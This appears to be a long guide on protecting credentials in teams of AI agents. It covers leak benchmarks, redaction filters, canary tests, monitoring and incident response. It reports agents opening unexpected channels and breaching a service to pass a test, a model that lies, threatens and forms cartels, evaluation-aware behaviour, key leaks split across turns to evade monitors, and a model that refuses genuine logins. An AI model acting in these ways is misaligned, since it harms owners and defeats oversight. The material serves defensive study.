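Judging by the last row of the table, checking the recipient seems to have contributed little here. A fixed list of permitted fields that ignored the recipient did almost as well on leaks and better on authorised values, so most of the advantage over complete redaction seems to come from having such a list. Checking the recipient matters when one agent may see a value and another may not. In a separate test on 2,092 values that needed protection, the fixed list let 50 reach added agents and the recipient check let none.

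Neither version can hide a value that it fails to detect, and undetected values made up 95.5% of what RECONS left exposed. The filter did worst on the arguments that agents send to tools, where 43.9% of unauthorised values remained exposed. Credentials should be easier to detect than diagnoses if the owner registers them with the filter. Deciding who may receive a credential is also simpler, since usually no other agent should.

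The paper doesn't measure how the filter affects task success. It cites two figures from *AgentLeak* for the loss from complete redaction, 30 to 65 percentage points in one passage and 4.7 points in another, and doesn't explain the difference. Instead, it scores how well a message keeps its meaning, and complete redaction got 99.3% and RECONS 83.5%. The higher score is odd for a filter that deletes more, and the paper doesn't treat it as evidence that complete redaction is more useful. An owner would have to measure the effect on the team's own tasks.

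### Refusing to act and checking the destination

Restrictions can also change how willing an agent is to act. *CredLeakBench* measures this by pairing each fake login page with a genuine one, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything. In the 512 directed scenarios, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In the 256 autonomous scenarios, the user asks it only to sort an inbox, which contains a message leading to a genuine or fake page. Half the scenarios in each setting use a fake page.

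The table shows how often each model submitted account information to a fake page (leaks) and how often it submitted a form on a genuine page (completion).

| Model | Leaks, directed | Completion, directed | Leaks, autonomous | Completion, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31% | 93% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 86% | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 88% | 14% | 56% |
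| GPT-5.6-luna | 50% | 91% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 100% | 9% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 97% | 40% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 41% | 55% |

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting, but mostly because it logged in less often on both fake and genuine pages. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, whose average accuracy across the two kinds of page fell from 81% to 55%. An agent that never logged in would score 50%. Logging in less was partly reasonable, since the user had asked only for a sorted inbox, but it means that a 2% leak rate doesn't show that the model can recognise a fake page.

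GPT-5-mini's results in the directed setting show the difference between asking for caution and giving the agent something to check.

| Change | Leaks before | Leaks after | Completion before | Completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to be suspicious of the address | 60% | 9% | 100% | 53% |
| The agent gets the official address and an instruction to compare it | 72% | 22% | 75% | 98% |

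Asking an agent to be cautious makes it less willing to log in but doesn't help it recognize genuine pages, so it rejects many of those too. Giving it the official address lets it tell the pages apart, so it can reject more fake pages and log in to genuine ones with less hesitation. Five of the seven models improved on both measures when given the official address. Gemini's completion rate barely changed, and Llama's fell by about 10 percentage points.

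The models' checks were often incomplete. When a page had the correct name but an unencrypted connection, each of the seven models submitted account information in 81% to 94% of directed cases. A program that compares the whole address, including the type of connection, would have caught these cases.

Refusing a fake login page also leaves the user's task unfinished. In another test, the agent had a genuine reason to log in and could find the right address in its records. The most successful model, GPT-5-mini, ignored the fake link and logged in safely in only 28% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked credentials, but it never finished the task either. It usually referred the problem to someone else.

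*CredLeakBench* tests deceptive web pages and emails, not requests from other agents, so its leak rates don't apply to a message from a teammate. Its comparison between caution and checking probably does apply, because a warning to distrust other agents could make the deployer refuse genuine releases too. The owner can tell agents to check, before sending a credential, that the recipient is the service that accepts it and that the connection is encrypted. This rule excludes every other agent, however trustworthy. The deployer can then refuse to send its key to the coder and still answer the coder's questions.

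### What agents gain by communicating

The most systematic evidence on the value of contact between agents is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program combined their results. In the others, they worked through a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so a team couldn't outperform a single agent simply by doing more work.

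| Task | Team | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Working through a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web research | Talking directly to one another | +9.2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily into parts that agents can work on separately. In planning, each step depends on the previous ones, and agents that split the work have to use part of their budget explaining it to one another. The 70% loss came from agents that didn't communicate at all, so cutting off contact doesn't help when a task shouldn't have been given to a team.

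Contact with a coordinator also helped contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator could check results before combining them. An owner who isolates agents to protect credentials may therefore lose this check on their work.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Models have improved since 2025, so many routine tasks may now be past that point, though owners also give agents harder tasks now. The study's statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing an arrangement to try than for predicting how much a team will gain.

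Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a larger benefit. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research tasks. For example, the team could look up the board members of many companies at once, while the single agent searched slowly and failed to find the answer.

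Some of that gain came from the team doing more work. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as much text as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as much, or nearly four times as much as a single agent. On a separate browsing test, the amount of text used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues' comparison used equal budgets, so it better measures the effect of contact itself.

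Anthropic's system achieved its 90.2% gain even though its workers reported only to the lead agent and couldn't coordinate with one another, which is encouraging for an owner who wants to limit contact. In early versions, the agents distracted one another with too many updates. But Anthropic also found that short, vague instructions led workers to repeat one another's searches, so the lead agent had to describe each task in detail. Limiting messages to a few fixed fields might cause the same problem.

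Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents at the time, because coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that in the company's later experiment on finding security flaws, agents that coordinated found about as many flaws for the same amount of text as agents that each searched a separate part of the code. The foundation expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents have to combine findings from different places and act before defenders respond.

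These studies measured performance but not leaks. They suggest that a team with separable tasks can keep most of the benefit of contact if its workers report only to a coordinator. The case for letting workers talk to each other directly is weaker, and an owner should allow it only where it measurably improves that team's own work.

### Contact without responsibility

More conversation doesn't necessarily make a team more careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided.

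Each team had a manager and eight coders who couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's result on this task didn't predict its result on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

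The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix the harm when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, which is normally what an owner wants, but no agent was responsible for the whole program.

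A group chat closed part of the gap for some models, and mutual review was unreliable even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of their tasks involved a credential. Still, a similar lapse could easily occur in the example team. The researcher might notice a token in the shared memory and ignore it, because cleaning the memory isn't part of its job. The owner could make the coordinator responsible for credential safety across the team and give it a short written policy. The coordinator would need the authority to stop a job and alert the owner, but it shouldn't get the other agents' keys, since that would put all the team's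 access in one place.

### Three positions on restriction

Some owners may prefer to keep agents isolated unless there is a reason to connect them. Without a channel between them, agents can't send one another keys, press one another for secrets or copy one another's bad habits. The security-flaw experiment suggests that isolation sometimes has little downside. Its main weakness is that agents may find a channel anyway, as OpenAI's did. Isolation may also become harder to maintain. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will interact much more often in shared code and markets, perhaps eventually more often than people interact with one another or with agents.

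Another approach is to let agents contact each other freely but limit what each one can reach. A research agent that holds no key that works elsewhere can't give one away, whoever asks. These limits also protect against leaks unrelated to contact, such as a token left in a public dataset. But messages between agents can also carry private data or harmful instructions, and a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its own authority, can do damage without holding any secret.

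The middle course is to let agents communicate through monitored channels. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes channels that separate agents' traffic from other traffic, and oversight layers that let a person intervene in what an agent does. OpenAI takes roughly the same view. It writes that "agent communication is not problematic behavior on its own", and it deploys agents that work on the same task and communicate through a tool built for that purpose. By its account, the problem in the July incident was that agents with different tasks communicated outside those boundaries.

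OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitor with what it learned from the incident. Monitoring also covers only the channels the owner knows about, and it can miss what it is looking for, as the undetected values in the RECONS test show.

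The Cooperative AI Foundation draws four lessons from recent incidents, and they give some support to each position. One is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone, so an owner can't show that a group is safe by testing its agents separately. Another is that similar agents may fail together, along with any monitor built on the same model. The foundation therefore recommends monitors built on a different model, ideally from a different developer.

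The foundation also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a hard goal has more reason to recruit help. It admits the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's agents pursued only the modest goal of passing their test. Finally, it says developers have to balance cooperation against both collusion and conflict. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company removed the training responsible. Teaching agents to distrust one another is therefore a risky substitute for limiting their access.

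Access limits are the strongest candidate for a first measure, because they still work when an agent finds an unexpected channel or a monitor misses a message. Monitored channels are a sensible addition for agents that need to work together. Isolation is most useful for agents whose tasks don't depend on one another, and for any agent that the owner can't yet stop from reading a dangerous credential.

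### Choosing a level for each pair of agents

The owner can decide separately for each pair of agents, first considering how much damage a leak could do. That depends on the most dangerous credential that either agent can read, including through its scripts and files. A key that only a credential broker can read doesn't count, although the broker still has to check each request. The owner then considers how far to trust the other agent, based on who operates it and whether the owner can inspect and erase its records. The table suggests the most contact to allow.

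| Most dangerous credential that either agent can read | Agents with the same owner | Known agent with another owner | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that works | Free text | Free text | Open contact |
| One that could do limited damage, such as a search key with a spending limit | Free text | Fixed fields | None |
| One that could do serious damage, such as the deployment key | Fixed fields | None | None |

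An agent that regularly reads strangers' text should move one column to the right, even if it has the same owner. Private data should count too, so an agent that can read customers' records doesn't belong in the first row, even if it has no key.

These are upper limits, and many pairs of agents will need less contact. To find out how much a pair needs, the owner can run the same set of tasks at two levels of contact and compare how many the team completes, what they cost and how often a person has to step in. About 20 tasks can be enough to detect a large effect. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 queries because early changes could raise success from 30% to 80%, which would be a rise from 6 successes to 16 in a test of 20 tasks. A rise from 14 to 15 could easily be chance and wouldn't justify more contact.

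If more contact does help, the owner can compare the benefit with the added risk. Suppose free text between the coder and the deployer saves $5 of the owner's time per job compared with fixed fields, but raises the chance of a leak by 0.1 percentage points. If a leaked deployment key would cause $50,000 of damage, the added risk costs an average of $50 per job, ten times the benefit. If a leaked search key would cause at most $500 of damage, the added risk costs at most 50 cents per job, so free text is the better choice. The increase in leak risk is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so the owner should check whether a pessimistic guess would change the decision.

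For the example team, assume that a broker holds the deployment key and that the harness keeps the other credentials where the agents can't read them. The procedure might then give these results:

- **Researcher and coordinator.** The researcher reports in free text, because its findings are too varied for fixed fields. The coordinator has no outside credential to give away.
- **Coordinator and deployer.** The table would allow free text, but a release request needs only a project, a version and a file fingerprint. Fixed fields are enough, and they make the request easier to check.
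- **Coder and deployer.** They start with fixed fields for error codes and test results. If unfamiliar errors often hold up releases, the owner can try filtered free text for failed releases only.
- **Coder and researcher.** They communicate through the coordinator, unless a test shows that direct questions save a worthwhile amount of time.

The team might still want to ask strangers about the unfamiliar error. The owner could give that job to a separate agent that runs on its own isolated machine, with no access to the shared memory and no credentials to hand over if a stranger asked for a token in return. The coordinator would send this agent the error message after a filter had checked it, and the coder would test any suggested repair in isolation before using it.

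## Testing a team of agents and replacing exposed credentials

The owner of the example team can test these limits with fake credentials planted as canaries. The best times to run the test are before the agents get real credentials and again whenever a model, tool or permission changes. No test catches everything, so the owner also needs a procedure for replacing a leaked credential.

### Planting a different canary at each source

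*PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoy credentials, traces the idea to Spitzner, who called them honeytokens. Juels and Rivest later applied it to passwords by storing decoys alongside the real ones. A thief who cracked a stolen password file couldn't tell which passwords were real, and using a decoy would set off an alarm.

In a team of agents, every source needs its own canary. The table shows what four of them might reveal.

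| Where the owner plants the canary | Where it turns up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The coder's environment variables | Shared memory | A script printed the canary and the coder saved the output |
| The coder's settings file | A message to the researcher | The coder sent the file or quoted from it |
| The deployer's environment variables | The researcher's log, but no message | The researcher's program inherited the deployer's variables |
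| An old note in shared memory | A search query | The researcher read the note and searched for its text |

Because the four canaries are different, the owner can identify the source of a leak and then trace its route from the times in the logs. Identical canaries would show only that something had leaked. When several agents receive the same file, each copy should contain a different canary so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

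A canary also has to be a string that wouldn't appear by chance. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, puts each canary in a single entry and makes some from random hexadecimal characters. A random canary that stands in for a credential should follow the real format, including any prefix and checksum.

### Running the test

The test needs a separate copy of the team, with stand-ins for the repository, the cloud provider and the search service. The stand-ins accept the canaries as if they were real credentials, so agents can finish their tasks. The owner then takes these steps:

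1. **Run ordinary tasks, including some that fail partway.**
2. **Run tasks with requests from peers.** A scripted agent can ask for a key, ask for a settings file that contains one, offer a repair in exchange for a token, or claim that the owner has approved the transfer. The owner should pair each improper request with a proper one, such as asking the deployer to run an approved release.
3. **Search every channel on the owner's map.**
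4. **Record leaks and completed tasks for each run.** The agents' own accounts aren't enough, as AE Studio's experiment showed. *CredLeakBench* instead compares fingerprints of the submitted data with its list of invented credentials.

Suppose 50 runs have these results:

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 36 | 9 |
| Leak | 4 | 1 |

The team leaked a credential in 10% of runs and completed the task in 80%, but it completed the task without a leak in only 72%. The owner should use this last figure to compare two versions of the team, because an agent can't raise it by refusing everything or by giving away keys to finish faster.

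El Yagoubi and colleagues got no false alarms when they searched for the exact canary, but this method misses copies that an agent has encoded, reversed or split up. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested detectors on prompts designed to extract credentials from a model. Plain text matching had an F1 score of 0.51, while a detector that used the model's internal activity reached 0.99.

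An owner who rents a model usually can't read its internal activity, but can still search for common encodings and for pieces of each canary. The owner should search the whole run at once as well as each message. Chauhan and Revankar point out that an agent could leak a key one character per turn, so that every message looks harmless.

### What a clean result proves

If the true leak rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

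p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest leak rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 50 test runs without a leak, a true leak rate of about 6% is still possible. It takes about 300 such runs to rule out a rate above 1%, and at 1% a team that did 100 jobs a week would still leak a credential about once a week.

At $2 and ten minutes per run, 300 runs cost $600 and take 50 hours, or five hours if ten copies of the team run in parallel. That is worth paying to protect a deployment key whose loss could cost $50,000, but 50 runs are probably enough for a search key with a spending limit.

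The calculation applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If an agent always leaks in some scenarios and never in others, the owner learns no more from the 300 runs than from running each scenario once. As many as 26% of similar scenarios could still cause a leak.

Leak rates can differ greatly between scenarios. In the *CredLeakBench* tests where the user asked the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted account information to 9.4% of fake pages with a misspelled address. When the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, the rate was 90.6%. An owner who had tested only misspelled addresses would have thought the model fairly safe.

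Running 300 different scenarios once each is therefore better than running one scenario 300 times. The owner can vary who asks, what they offer, how urgent the task is, where the credential is stored and how long the agents have been working. If a scenario has already caused a leak, repeating it a few times is still useful because it shows how often the leak happens.

### When a test misleads

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other agencies, warns that agents may behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. A test that uses canary keys could therefore understate or overstate the risk of a leak. An agent might guard a canary more carefully than a real key because it expects somebody to check, or post the canary freely because a fake key can't hurt anyone.

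A label such as "test-key" makes it easy for an agent to recognize a canary as fake. *CredLeakBench* gives its invented credentials an explicit prefix, which prevents confusion with real ones but might also let a model recognize them as fake. Chauhan and Revankar generate canaries from statistical models of real credentials, then test whether software can distinguish the canaries from real credentials. An owner can check whether agents recognize canaries by running the same tasks with realistic canaries and with obviously fake ones. If the leak rates differ, the agents are probably reacting to the canaries' appearance, and they may also recognize the realistic ones to a lesser degree.

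A model provider's filter can also end a run early, for example because a scripted request for a key looks like a hacking attempt. The run then has no leak, but the agent never had to decide what to do. If a filter ends 20 of 50 runs and the other 30 are clean, the owner should count only those 30, which leave a leak rate of up to 9.5% possible, and report the other 20 separately. The filter may well protect the real team too, but the provider could change it without notice.

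### Leaving canaries in place

Canaries can also raise an alarm after the team starts real work. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), its current guide to handling security incidents, recommends monitoring such decoys, and checking them during an investigation because they may show what an attacker did.

Chauhan and Revankar estimate the chance that a decoy catches a thief who takes one visible credential at random:

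P = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the thief can see, *k* is the number of canaries, and β is the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With one real key, three canaries and a detector that misses 10%, the chance is 67.5%. If the harness or a broker keeps every real key out of the agents' text, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 90%.

The estimate fails if the thief can tell which key is real, for instance because a settings file shows which one the database uses. An honest agent may also try a canary, fail to log in and raise a false alarm. Putting canaries where no task requires agents to look should make false alarms less common.

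### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many owners never revoke a leaked secret. The best recent figures come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing secrets. For its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the company retested secrets that it had found in public code on GitHub in 2022 and confirmed as valid. In January 2026, more than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier.

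GitGuardian's figures for secrets found in later years are 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The figures cover different groups of secrets, but the small differences between them suggest that owners who revoke a secret usually do so within the first year, and that most other owners never do.

GitGuardian explains that replacing a secret can break whatever still uses the old one. Teams copy secrets into build systems, software packages and other companies' tools, and an owner who doesn't know where all the copies are may prefer to do nothing. The map of where each credential travels shows which agents will stop working when that credential is replaced.

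The figures may not apply to the example team because they cover only public code, and only secrets whose validity GitGuardian could check automatically. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets can do little damage, so some owners may have ignored them deliberately. But secrets also leak in private conversations. In 2025, 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded for its customers began outside code, in tools such as Slack. It rated 56.7% of those as critical, compared with 43.7% of incidents found only in code. People often share secrets in these tools while fixing an urgent problem, which is also when agents tend to borrow keys.

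### Responding to a leak

When a real credential leaks, the owner can follow these steps in order:

1. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the message that contains the credential, the shared memory, the agents' session logs and the service's own log. NIST advises protecting these records from changes and limiting who can read them.
2. **Revoke the credential and every token derived from it.** This includes refresh tokens and any tokens that an agent obtained by exchange, which may otherwise keep working.
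3. **Stop the agents that hold copies.** Pausing them is better than deleting them, because their context windows are also evidence. A paused agent can't look for another key when the old one fails.
4. **Clear shared memory and logs.** The revoked credential is harmless, but agents may waste time trying it or follow the example of posting one. The search should cover every machine. In data from one large attack, GitGuardian found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.
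5. **Review all use since the first exposure.** The review should start when the credential leaked, not when somebody noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that misuse of a trusted agent's identity can leave logs that look legitimate, so the owner should compare each request with the task that was supposed to require it. NIST adds that investigators should also check systems not known to be targets, since the attack might otherwise continue there.
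6. **Issue narrower replacements.** The new credential should permit less, expire sooner and belong to only one agent. The Australian Signals Directorate lists static keys and keys shared between agents among those that attackers can steal.
7. **Rerun the test.** Suppose the coder leaked a canary in 15% of runs before the repair, about the overall rate in AE Studio's experiment. If nothing had improved, 20 clean runs in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. They are good evidence that the repair helped, but they don't show that the rate is now close to zero.

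GitHub recommends writing a separate guide for each type of secret. The example team would need three short guides, because the search company, the repository service and the cloud provider each revoke keys differently.

The owner should finish revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones. The makers of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, replaced their credentials after a theft in late February 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, they didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

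On March 19, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. Aqua Security's own account, *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), reports that staff contained this attack in about three hours, but that the attacker returned on March 22. The company attributes the attacker's continued access to credentials that the first replacement had missed. OSV's explanation is slightly different, and both may be correct. In either case, an agent or thief with one working credential may be able to collect the credentials that replace it.

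In a routine replacement, the old and new keys can both stay valid for a while so that nothing stops working. After a leak, a short interruption is usually safer than keeping the exposed key valid.

### Revoking quickly without losing evidence

A thief can keep using a stolen credential while its owner collects evidence. But if the owner revokes it too early, the thief may notice and stop before the owner learns what the thief wanted. NIST advises balancing quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further. It warns that a deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access, and it advises consulting lawyers before letting an attack continue under observation.

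GitGuardian's guides differ on the order of steps. Its guide for secrets in public code puts revocation first and allows about three minutes for it. Another, for teams that aren't sure what a secret is used for, puts replacement sixth, after checking the logs and finding out what will break. The second order is risky for a powerful credential, because an investigation can take hours. An owner who already has a list of credentials can skip most of the investigation.

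Much of the conflict disappears if the harness saves logs and shared memory where the agents can't change them. The owner then needs only a minute or two to save the rest. Revocation rarely destroys evidence, because the service keeps its record of earlier requests and can record later attempts to use the revoked credential. Clearing memory and deleting agents do destroy evidence, so those steps can wait until the copies are safe.

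The owner should revoke a dangerous credential before copying the evidence if copying would take more than a few minutes. For example, a thief with the deployment key could delete every server while the owner is still copying files. If the exposed credential is a search key with a spending limit, leaving it active and monitoring its use for an hour might cost a few dollars and reveal who has it.

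### A leaked repository token, hour by hour

Suppose the researcher also needs to read the project's code. In one version of the team, the coder and the researcher share a 90-day repository token that can read and write code. In the other, the coder has a one-hour token and the researcher has its own read-only token.

At 9:00 the coder posts on a message board that the team shares with a contractor's agents, asking for help with a failed request. It pastes its token into the post. The one-hour token has 40 minutes left.

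| Time | Shared 90-day token | Separate one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | An unknown program downloads the code | An unknown program downloads the code |
| 10:00 | The program adds a security flaw to the code | The repository service refuses the change, because the token expired at 9:40 |
| 11:00 | A routine scan finds the token on the board | A routine scan finds the token on the board |
| 11:05 | The owner saves the evidence and revokes the token, which stops both agents' access | The owner saves the evidence, revokes the coder's refresh token and current access token, and pauses the coder |
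| 12:00 | The owner is still separating the program's requests from those of two agents | The owner has found the download among the coder's requests |
| 13:00 | The owner finds the added flaw and removes it | The owner issues a narrower token and starts the canary test |
| 15:00 | The owner issues separate tokens and starts the canary test | The coder returns to work |
| 17:00 | Both agents return to work | No further action on the token |

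Outsiders could use the shared token for 125 minutes and the one-hour token for 40 minutes. Without the scan, the shared token could have worked for up to 90 days, while the one-hour token would still have expired at 9:40. The harness gave the coder a new token at 9:40, but that token never appeared on the board.

Separate tokens also saved work. The researcher lost no time, and the coder was unavailable for about four hours instead of six. The owner had only one agent's requests to check and no altered code to repair. An alert for expired tokens used from unfamiliar addresses would have caught the refused request at 10:00 and warned the owner an hour before the scan did.

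Neither arrangement prevented the download, and both would have let the program change the code at 9:20. The owner therefore has to review the downloaded code for credentials. According to GitGuardian, 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Any secret in the downloaded code has been exposed since 9:20, so the owner needs to revoke and replace it too.
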